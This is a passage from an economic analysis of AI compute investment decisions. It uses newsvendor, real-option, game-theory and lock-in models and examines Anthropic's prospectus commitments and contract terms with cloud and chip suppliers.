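The last row uses Anthropic's ratio for the third quarter of 2026. The penalty changes the order far more than the fall in revenue does, but nobody has measured it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves. If that is right, falling behind would be extremely expensive. But Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. A customer lost in one quarter may come back in the next, so the penalty for a short delay could be small.

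The firm would also need to order less in advance if it could rent extra compute at short notice. If short-term compute costs e, ordering too little costs the firm only e − c per unit, and the best percentile becomes (e − c)/(e − s). At an illustrative price of 1.5, that is the 33rd percentile. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic rented $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year agreements. It still couldn't meet all the demand. Developers can't count on the short-term market to cover a large shortfall, so they have to order more in advance.

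### Why average revenue is a poor guide

The figure of 2.08 is Anthropic's total revenue divided by its total spending on compute. The formula needs the revenue from the last unit ordered, which could be very different.

Revenue per unit of additional capacity could be lower because a firm that is short of compute has reason to serve its best-paying customers first. The additional capacity then goes to work that customers value less, and the firm may have to cut its prices for everyone to fill it. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

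It could also be higher, because most of Anthropic's compute doesn't serve customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving them took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. Revenue was nearly $7 for every dollar spent on serving customers. If Anthropic was turning away people who would have paid that much, another dollar of serving capacity would have been worth far more than $2.08. But $7 is too high as a general estimate, because Anthropic needs the research to have a model to sell.

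Quarterly changes in revenue and compute spending give a rough idea of how much revenue additional compute brings in. The figures below are calculated from Sacra's data.

| Change in 2026 | Added revenue | Added compute cost | Revenue per added dollar | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second quarter | $6.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.15 | 68th |
| Second to third quarter | $5.4 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.25 | 20th |

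These ratios aren't true marginal returns either, because some of the compute added in the third quarter will train models that earn money later, and some of the added cost came from the higher price of short-term capacity. But a ratio that falls from 3.15 to 1.25 in three months is a poor basis for a multi-year order.

Earlier forecasting mistakes also affect the average. Amodei explained this on the podcast with a simplified developer that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference. Each dollar of inference brings in $3, so if demand matches the forecast, revenue is $150 billion and profit is $50 billion. If customers want only $90 billion of output, inference takes $30 billion of the compute, the other $70 billion goes to research, and the company loses $10 billion. If they want $210 billion, inference takes $70 billion, leaving $30 billion for research,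 and profit rises to $110 billion. A high ratio of revenue to compute is therefore partly a sign that the developer ordered too little. Anthropic links the rise in its ratio to capacity that it bought 12–18 months earlier, before demand surged.

Amodei's example also shows that researchers can use a developer's surplus compute. But he expects diminishing returns. Increasing training compute from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by 1.4, which is about 15% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The surplus has some value, though probably less than it cost.

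### The option to wait

The newsvendor formula assumes a fixed order date, but a firm can also wait until it knows more. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat the chance to make an irreversible investment as an option whose value the firm gives up when it invests.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 60 with equal probability, measured at the date of investment. Its average value is 120, so building now yields an expected profit of 20. If the firm waits a year and learns the value, it builds only in the good case and makes 80. The good case has a probability of one half and the profit comes a year later, so at a discount rate of 10% waiting is worth 0.5 × 80/1.1, or about 36. The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

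By itself, more uncertainty about AI demand strengthens the case for waiting. If the possible values were 220 and 20, building now would still yield 20 on average, but waiting would be worth about 55, because the firm would avoid a larger loss and keep a larger gain.

Rivals can make waiting worth less than building now. If a competitor has probability p of taking the whole opportunity during the year, waiting is worth (1 − p) × 36. That falls below 20, the value of building now, once p is more than about 45%. A competitor can also remove the advantage of waiting by taking only part of the market. If its head start is certain to reduce the good outcome by a fifth, from 180 to 144, waiting is worth 0.5 × 44/1.1 = 20, the same as building now.

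In this industry a rival can take the inputs as well as the customers. Eiswert lists shortages of power, advanced chip manufacturing, memory, networking and land. If a firm waits, a rival may already have reserved the grid connection or the chip maker's output for the next year. This sort of pre-emption could matter even if customers switch models easily.

Waiting also helps only if the firm learns more about which outcome is coming. If it still couldn't tell after a year, it would face the same choice as before, now worth only 20/1.1, or about 18. Recent evidence may leave firms in this position. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) considers both continued exponential growth and a market close to saturation possible. Another quarter of data may not be enough to tell which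 is happening.

A firm can also delay part of the project. It might spend 35 now on land, power and a building, and decide in a year whether to spend the other 65 on chips. In the good case it would buy the chips and gain a net 115. In the bad case it would not buy them, and might sell the site for 25. Discounted at 10%, this plan is worth about 29, which is better than building everything now but worse than waiting with no rivals. It makes sense when power connections are scarce, because the firm secures its place in the queue without paying for most of the equipment, but it doesn't help if chips are just as scarce.

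### When a rival builds too

Eiswert says the large cloud companies must either invest aggressively or fall behind, and that investing "remains the dominant strategy regardless of competitor behavior". A strategy is dominant if it is a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. If investing is dominant for every firm, all of them investing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

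Whether he is right depends on the payoffs. The table below shows illustrative profits for two identical firms that each decide whether to build. The three columns of profits differ only in what happens when both build.

| Choices | Moderate demand | Strong demand | Glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| Only one builds | 18 for the builder, 2 for the other | 18 for the builder, 2 for the other | 18 for the builder, 2 for the other |
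| Both build | 6 each | 14 each | −5 each |

With moderate demand, each firm does better by building, whatever the other does. It makes 18 rather than 10 if the other holds back, and 6 rather than 2 if the other builds. Both therefore build and make 6 each, though they would have made 10 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With strong demand, both also build, but they make 14 each and would not have done better by both holding back. An outsider who saw only the construction couldn't tell which of the two cases it was.

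In a glut, building is no longer the dominant strategy. A firm that expects its rival to build is better off holding back and making 2 than building and losing 5. Eiswert's claim therefore holds only if a firm that builds alongside its rivals still does better than one that drops out.

Firms have to decide whether to build before they know what demand will be. In an example where a glut has probability g and demand is otherwise strong, a firm whose rival builds can expect a payoff of 14 − 19g from building too, or 2 from holding back. It should therefore build if g is below about 63%. But once g exceeds about 21%, both firms would be better off if neither built, so between 21% and 63% each firm's best response to a rival that builds leaves them both worse off than if they had held back. Their customers may still gain, because overbuilding makes compute cheaper.

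The evidence from 2026 looks more like strong demand than a glut, since Anthropic and the large cloud companies all report more demand than they can serve. But this evidence concerns capacity ordered one or two years ago, and some of the demand comes from firms trying to keep up with each other. Eiswert calls this competition a "Red Queen" dynamic, after the *Through the Looking-Glass* character who must run to stay in place, and he expects firms to keep investing even if returns on individual projects shrink.

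Firms choose how much to build, not just whether to build. Amodei compares the industry to a Cournot model, in which a few firms each choose a quantity and the total determines the price. In the simplest version, two identical firms each build a third more than would maximise their joint profit. Each still makes a profit, but 11% less than it would have if both had built the smaller amount.

The Cournot model also predicts that a firm should build less when its rival builds more, because the rival's capacity lowers the price. A race for the best model could have the opposite effect. Amodei asked Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, whether $1 trillion a year of compute brought much more benefit than $300 billion. Patel said it did if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. If he is right, building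 more isn't a dominant strategy at every scale, and a firm may do best by letting a rival overspend. The same question affects whether a developer would risk pausing alone.

### What executives have said

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave the best-known defence of early building in July 2024, when a Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He reasoned that Alphabet could use any surplus across its other businesses, and that the equipment would remain useful for a long time. In terms of the newsvendor formula, he was claiming that both the salvage value s and the penalty for falling behind were high.

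Events have so far supported Pichai's remark. Two years later, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, and Alphabet has since had to rent capacity from other firms. However, Alphabet was spending $13 billion a quarter when he made the remark and now spends about four times as much, so the current spending could be a mistake even if the earlier spending was right.

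Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument on a podcast in September 2025. He accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought being too slow was the greater risk. By July 2026 he was pointing to existing demand. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told Bloomberg that customers still wanted more AI computing power than the industry could supply, which gave Meta confidence that building more would be a good investment.

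Amodei has put more weight on the opposite risk, of buying too much compute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he described a "real dilemma", because data centres take years to set up and it is uncertain how fast AI's economic value will grow. He illustrated it with figures in the podcast interview two months later. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could try to buy $1 trillion a year of compute. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". At fivefold growth, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill.

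The newsvendor formula leaves out the risk of ruin because it treats a large loss as the sum of many small ones. A crude correction is to add a ruin cost of 2 to each surplus unit, equal to the penalty for running short. This lowers the best order from the 75th percentile to the 51st. In reality, ruin comes suddenly, when a firm can no longer pay, so its cost depends heavily on how much other income the firm has. Alphabet can fall back on its advertising business and Anthropic has no such business, so Pichai and Amodei could both be right about their own companies.

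Amodei's caution left Anthropic short of compute. Sacra estimates that the company's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, close to the tenfold growth that he had been unwilling to bet on, and it has had to fill part of the shortfall with expensive short-term compute. Ordering $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 would still have been reckless, because even if revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, it will be only about $480 billion a year by then. Anthropic has become less cautious since the interview. Understanding AI concludes that the company's annual revenue now has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend.

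### Executives' incentives and cheap funding

Amodei also said that some of Anthropic's competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet". He is not neutral, but he may be right. The models above assume that a firm weighs its own gains and losses, but executives make the decision, using money from lenders and shareholders.

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on growth instead of returning it to shareholders, because a bigger company brings them more power and pay. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that managers who worry about their reputations may copy one another's investments, since a mistake that everyone makes does less harm to any one manager's reputation. An executive who misses the boom by building less than everyone else can't point to others who made the same mistake. Even if no company's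 profits depended on keeping up, these motives would lead companies to build because others are building, as in the two-firm game.

This is hard to test from outside. Jensen would predict the halt in share buybacks at Alphabet and Meta, but a company that had found unusually good projects would stop buying back shares too.

Cheap funding is easier to observe. The five largest builders together paid a little over $10 billion in interest in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, which is small beside their profits. Low interest rates affect the choice between building now and waiting in two opposite ways. They reduce the loss from delay. In the earlier example, a discount rate of 5% raises the value of waiting from 36 to 38. But they also make future earnings worth more today, which raises the value of the data centre. If both its possible values rose by a tenth, building now would yield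 32 and waiting 47. The risk of pre-emption needed to justify building now would then fall from 45% to about 31%. Cheap funding therefore adds to rivalry as an explanation, because it makes firms respond to a weaker threat.

Funding became harder to get during 2026, and firms' responses give some indication of how much it matters. In July investors showed unusually little enthusiasm for a $25 billion bond issue from Amazon, and a debt analyst at Fitch Ratings doubted whether the large cloud companies would ever earn a return on their spending. Amazon and Alphabet still plan to spend more in 2027. Oracle, whose debt was about 2.5 times its sales in 2025, comes closer to a real test of whether scarcer funding stops a firm from building. S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade in July, citing its AI spending, but the company kept building, partly with its customers'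 prepayments. Rivalry or an executive's desire for growth could explain that more easily than cheap debt alone.

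## What has been promised, and how much of it can be undone

How easily a firm can change its plans depends on the contracts it has already signed. Press reports often add together chips a company has bought, chips it has promised to rent from 2028, and chips it only expects to need, even though these limit its options to very different degrees. The table lists seven kinds of obligation, roughly from hardest to easiest to get out of.

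| Obligation | What leaving involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owned asset | The owner has already paid and gets back only the resale value | Amazon's Rainier campus, which trains and runs Anthropic's models |
| Debt | The borrower must repay with interest, whatever it did with the money | Amazon's $25 billion bond issue of July 2026 |
| Lease not yet begun | Rent starts on delivery, and the tenant usually can't withdraw before then | Chips that Anthropic will lease through Broadcom from 2027 |
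| Take-or-pay contract | The buyer pays a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity | Anthropic's $110 billion minimum with Amazon |
| Contract conditional on the supplier | The deal can lapse if the supplier fails to secure money, a site or permits | $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with Lambda |
| Contract terminable on notice | The buyer pays until the notice period ends | Anthropic's capacity from SpaceX |
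| Announced intention | Nobody can demand payment | The $500 billion Stargate plan, as OpenAI and its partners announced it in January 2025 |

The ranking is rough, because the cost of leaving also depends on the market. In a shortage, an owner can sell chips or rent them out at a good price, and may leave more cheaply than a customer with years of minimum payments left. One data centre can also involve several obligations. A cloud provider may have borrowed to buy the chips, leased the building and rented out the capacity under a take-or-pay contract. If its customer went bankrupt, the provider would still owe the bank and the landlord.

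### Anthropic's $895.4 billion

Anthropic's share prospectus records in unusual detail what one developer has promised. The company published it on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times, ending with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before its shares began trading on 19 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the October version, like the confidential drafts, left the table of contractual obligations blank.

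Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November, listing about $895.4 billion in promised purchases and rent, almost entirely for computing capacity. Of this, $69.8 billion was due in the 12 months after 30 September. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion and the 12-month figure to $70.7 billion, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports. The commitments run to 2045, but $451.6 billion of them fall before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

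After the first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030 and about $30 billion a year from then to 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. That rate would have to grow by about 70% to equal the average annual payment through 2030, and that would leave nothing for staff or other expenses.

The first year of payments looks manageable. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what was due in the following 12 months. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the share sale and a private placement then raised $107.3 billion, a little of which went to existing shareholders.

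Press totals for Anthropic's commitments have ranged from $475 billion to $895 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud contracts with six suppliers |
| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in an earlier, confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute deals, plus an estimate for capacity arriving in 2028–2031 |
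| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion, plus leases of chips |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in the October prospectus, including estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on 2 November, excluding deals without fixed sums |

The $475 billion in Kahn's article is the sum of contracts with SpaceX ($120.5 billion), Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and two smaller cloud providers, Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion). Tom's Hardware reached a total of $782–807 billion by adding $161.2 billion of equipment leases involving the chip maker Broadcom, about $20 billion of hardware from AMD, and an estimated $125–150 billion for later deliveries of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

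These sums combine minimums and maximums. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, but it will spend at most $120.5 billion with SpaceX. For this reason, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating a similar MarketWatch estimate of $807 billion as fixed liabilities. The $542–567 billion total in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) also includes an estimate for capacity that Anthropic won't receive until 2028 or later.

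Reuters took the $518 billion figure from a draft it saw in September. In *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, carried by CNA, Reuters reported that about 80% of the sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom made up $413.7 billion of the total, which is consistent with that share. Most of the rest was for SpaceX capacity that Anthropic could largely cancel at 90 days' notice.

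Anthropic's own total is larger because it covers more contracts. The obligations table accounts for only $320.0 billion of it, according to National Law Review, and most of the other $575.4 billion appears to be leases that have not begun and commitments signed after September. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion under arrangements without fixed sums, which probably include the AMD hardware and the later TPUs. Without those two items, the deals that Tom's Hardware lists come to $637 billion, so very roughly $260 billion must come from agreements that Anthropic doesn't describe individually. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts, including some with former cryptocurrency miners and data centre start-ups.

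### Payments that don't depend on use

The minimum spending commitments with the three big cloud companies are take-or-pay contracts. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports the amounts below for Google and Microsoft, which are from the 10 November amendment.

| Supplier | Minimum spend | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
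| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7.2 billion |

Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic spends less than it promised Amazon, it must pay the difference, which lawyers call a true-up. If it bought only $80 billion of the promised $110 billion in services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract, and the Google and Microsoft deals have similar terms.

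Anthropic has committed to spend a minimum amount with Amazon, but it can choose what the machines do, and the minimum would stay the same even if it trained its models in a completely different way. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't divide the commitment by type of chip, so the company may also have some choice of hardware within what Amazon offers. If only the ten-year total counts, Anthropic could slow down by spending little in one year and making it up later, but a separate minimum for each year would prevent that.

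The Broadcom leases tie Anthropic more tightly to particular hardware. Anthropic will pay about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, for TPU equipment on five-year leases that neither side can cancel except on default. If a better chip appeared in 2028, Anthropic could rent it too, but would still have to pay for the TPUs.

Anthropic has kept more choice in Anthropic Direct, its programme for setting up dedicated data centres. Partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic leases compute from them. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a close reading of the 2 November filing, reports that the company secures data centre space early but delays committing to chips until its needs "are more certain". Building in stages like this keeps an option open, because a company can be tied to a site for 20 years without having decided which chips to put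 there. But some of the Direct capacity is already committed to a particular chip.

### What could fall away

Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion (24%) is under contracts that one side can already terminate or that depend on something the supplier hasn't yet secured, such as financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Muppidi and Huang are therefore right that Anthropic largely can't back out. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was expected to fall due by September 2027, so ending these contracts would do little to reduce payments before then.

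These conditions mainly protect Anthropic from paying for capacity that never arrives. They don't let it leave because it has changed its mind, but it can gain a way out when a supplier misses a condition. In August 2026 it signed a $34.9 billion agreement with Lambda, which had to secure the lease of a site by a certain date. Lambda missed the date, so either company may now cancel, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд*. Neither has given notice, and Anthropic says it has no current plan to. Anthropic is short of compute, so the right to cancel isn't worth much to it at the moment.

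Nscale's contract gives Anthropic less room to leave, allowing it only in limited cases, such as missed targets for delivery or availability. Nscale has to use its best efforts to raise the money for the project, and it bills Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. If lenders became unwilling to finance data centres, Anthropic might owe Nscale much less than $44.6 billion, but it would also have far less compute than it had planned.

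Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those companies to sell compute. If he is right, though, more suppliers will fail to meet their conditions, and much of the $213.8 billion could disappear without any decision by Anthropic.

Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX for capacity are its easiest large commitment to leave. Together they cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Their initial periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could be out of one by early April and the other by the end of May. It would pay roughly $9 billion in total over the two notice periods.

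Most or all of this seems to lie outside the $213.8 billion. The $4.3 billion expected from that group of contracts by September 2027 would cover less than two months of SpaceX capacity at the full rate. SpaceX's termination rights also weren't yet exercisable when the accounts closed.

Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total, $213.8 billion is avoidable, which leaves about $682 billion that it can't easily escape. If the total includes everything Anthropic might pay SpaceX until 2029, around $90 billion more is avoidable, and the fixed part falls to about $590 billion.

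### Who pays if Anthropic can't

Suppliers have promised to bear some of the loss if Anthropic fails. thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders have reason to want a financially stronger company to back its leases.

*Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, a UA.News article relaying *Fortune*'s reporting, describes a $63 billion deal of this kind from October 2026. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company, which will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the difference.

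Suppose that $50 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion. Broadcom has guaranteed 72.5% of the $50 billion, or $36.25 billion, so it pays the $16.25 billion of that amount that the sale doesn't cover. The lenders are still short by $13.75 billion. Broadcom's exposure could reach about $43 billion if the equipment were worthless and about $59 billion were outstanding.

The size of the loss depends on who else would want the chips. Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA thinks TPUs would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, says these guarantees may make each loan safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Broadcom would have to pay on its guarantee under the same conditions that were hurting its chip sales.

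Broadcom has also made it easier for Anthropic to keep paying by letting it cover some of its quarterly rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert at 85% of the market price, so $100 of notes buys about $118 of shares. The arrangement could get Anthropic through a bad year without default, but that is also when it would cost existing shareholders the most.

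Other suppliers release money to Anthropic as it grows. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Google and AMD also make some of their funding conditional on leases or on their equipment entering service. A developer that slowed its expansion would have fewer new bills but would get such funding later or not at all.

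### What customers have promised in return

At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion, about $1 for every $65 that Anthropic has committed to its suppliers. Many of these customers can leave at short notice.

Anthropic's commitments are less alarming than they sound, because they run for up to 19 years and a business can last a long time on customers who are free to leave, as supermarkets do. However, a supermarket that loses shoppers can order less the next week, while Anthropic can't reduce its biggest bills that quickly. Anthropic tells investors that it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

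The company is trying to narrow the gap. Kahn reports that it offers lower prices to business customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum spends that they can't cancel. Customers who accept give up the freedom to leave in return for cheaper compute, as Anthropic did on a larger scale with Google and Amazon. Most have so far preferred to keep that freedom, which seems sensible given how often a different company takes the lead with the best model.

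Some of the largest suppliers also sell Claude, Anthropic's model. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. If demand for Claude fell, these companies would lose sales while Anthropic was asking them for easier terms. That might make them more willing to help, although all three also develop competing models.

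### The largest builders and OpenAI

Five large technology companies have disclosed roughly $3.2 trillion of future leases and purchases, about three and a half times Anthropic's total. A future data centre lease may run for 15 years or more once it starts. Orders for servers and chips usually come due much sooner, so a company that stopped ordering would work through them faster than through its leases.

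The $3.2 trillion is a sum of future payments that includes spending unrelated to AI, since companies such as Amazon buy and lease many other things. It counts a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due next month. It also overlaps with what developers owe. Google may have promised to buy servers that Anthropic has promised to rent, and adding the two promises would count the same servers twice.

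A cloud provider's own commitments look safe because its customers have agreed to minimum spends. If Google had to release Anthropic from part of its $121.3 billion commitment, Google would still owe its landlords and chip suppliers, but it could cover the loss from other income. A small cloud provider that had borrowed against a single contract might not survive such a loss, so it has much less room to reduce a customer's commitment.

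OpenAI's figures need the most care, because projections and contracts have often appeared together. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The large contracts it had signed by then came to $588 billion: $250 billion for cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion for cloud services from Amazon, both agreed that autumn, and a reported $300 billion deal with Oracle.

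OpenAI has since projected spending of $600 billion and then $856 billion. These projections cover a chosen set of years and include compute that the company has yet to order, so the first figure's closeness to the sum of those three contracts is a coincidence. The second projection was $256 billion, or 43%, higher, but OpenAI would owe more only when it signed for more compute. Until then, it could cut the projection again without a supplier's permission.

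The same is true of the annual spending plans that cloud companies give to investors. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion in October without breaking any contract. But companies have already ordered part of what they plan to buy, so they can't always cut the whole plan.

### Contracts that have changed

Signed contracts can also change if both sides agree. Microsoft got out of a contract it had signed with Oracle in 2023, and Nvidia has reduced its guarantee for a site meant for OpenAI.

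Microsoft's exit is the better evidence that a customer can get out of a commitment. A supplier's willingness to release a customer depends on whether it can find another. Oracle claims to have renewed or resold all of its expiring GPU contracts at higher prices, and a supplier in that position may gain by letting a customer leave early. This is weak evidence of what would happen in a slump, when nobody else would want the capacity.

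Nvidia's change did not necessarily give OpenAI more freedom. A guarantor promises to pay the landlord or lender if the tenant doesn't. When the guarantor promises less, the tenant still owes the same rent, but the landlord and its lenders carry more of the risk. They may charge more or build less. This matters most to anyone relying on supplier guarantees to support a project, because the guarantor can also change its plans.

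Anthropic's contracts changed quickly during the autumn of 2026, mostly to increase its commitments. Between the draft that Reuters saw and the 10 November amendment, its minimum commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to at least $47.2 billion. The ceiling on its SpaceX spending had risen from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion by late October. Suppliers readily reopen contracts to sell more, but so far there are far fewer examples of them agreeing to sell less, partly because hardly any customers have needed to ask.

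### What flexibility costs

The 90-day notice clause gives Anthropic the most freedom, and Anthropic probably pays a high price for it. Its $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 may well have come from SpaceX. Anthropic doesn't name the seller, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

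*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) connects this purchase with the company's move from an operating profit to an operating loss, which the purchase only partly explains. Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, and without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The fall in its adjusted margin from 19% to 15% is a better guide to the effect of short-term compute, because the company attributes that fall mainly to it.

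Flexible capacity is worth its higher price if the firm leaves early enough. Suppose a five-year contract costs 1 unit a year and flexible capacity costs 1.5. A firm that needs the capacity for all five years pays 5 under the contract and 7.5 for the flexible option. The flexible option is cheaper only if the firm leaves within three years and four months. If the firm could re-let the unused years of the contract at half price, the flexible option would be cheaper only if it left within two and a half years.

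A developer that expects to need all its compute for five years should sign a long contract. One that thinks it may have to change hardware or slow down within two years should pay extra for a shorter one. Most of Anthropic's contracts suit a company that expects to keep growing.

Other clauses are cheaper but give less protection. Billing on delivery protects a customer from paying for late or missing capacity, but not from a fall in demand. Delaying the choice of chips lets the customer keep its hardware options open, but the best chips may sell out. A general minimum spend with a cloud provider lets the customer change its research method, and perhaps its chips, but the customer still has to pay if it stops using the service.

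A notice clause can also work against the customer. SpaceX, which trains competing models that could use the machines, can end its agreements with Anthropic on the same 90 days' notice. It could give notice as early as January 2027, about nine months before Anthropic expects to start paying for nearly all of the conditional capacity that might replace SpaceX's machines.

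## Path dependence and lock-in

Anthropic's contracts will all end eventually, and most of its chips will be obsolete before the last contract ends. But a technology can stay in use long after the equipment that first supported it has gone. The British engineer George Stephenson built early railways with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he was used to that width from horse-drawn coal tramways. Nothing built to that width in his day is still running, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use his gauge, as Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*. Most engineers have favoured a wider gauge. But track and trains wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is already there, and a railway that changed its gauge without its neighbours could no longer run trains onto their lines.

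Path dependence is a process in which early choices or accidents affect which later outcomes are possible or cheap to reach. It can end in lock-in, where leaving the current technology costs more than any single actor will bear, even if another technology would have worked better.

Sunk costs, switching costs and better technology can all look like lock-in from outside. A sunk cost is one that no later decision can recover. It helps explain why a firm keeps an old machine running, because the old machine needs only power and repairs, while the firm would have to buy a new one. That effect lasts only as long as the machine. A switching cost is what a firm would have to pay to change, such as the wages of engineers who rewrite its code for a different chip. If the firm can pay that and come out ahead, it isn't locked in. A technology may also dominate because it is better, in which case people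 would choose it again if they started over.

### Arthur's model

The economist Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if firms become more efficient as they grow, the market will go to whichever firm gets a good start. In the 1980s, the economist W. Brian Arthur took up the problem by treating the growth of a market as a series of partly random events (Santa Fe Institute, *W. Brian Arthur*). His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presented the standard model.

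Suppose technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter gets 10 points for choosing their preferred technology or 8 for choosing the other, plus one point for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose.

| Adopter | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
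| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A | 5 |

The sixth adopter prefers B by two points but chooses A, because each earlier adopter adds one point to the option they chose and A leads by three adopters. Everyone who arrives later will choose A too. In general, lock-in begins when the lead exceeds the strength of the preference divided by the value each adopter adds. Here that threshold is 2/1, or two adopters.

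Until one technology gets three adopters ahead and locks in, each new adopter moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so either technology could win. Lock-in takes nine adopters on average, and there is a 94% chance that it happens within 21. If each adopter added only a tenth of a point, the lead would have to exceed 20, and lock-in would take an average of 441 adopters.

Lock-in also gets harder to reverse over time. When A leads by three, the next adopter who prefers B would choose it if given a subsidy of just over one point. After 100 more adopters choose A, the subsidy would have to exceed 101 points.

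Adoption can also make a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best dam sites. An early lead then pushes later adopters towards the alternative, and with two equal groups of adopters the market ends up evenly split.

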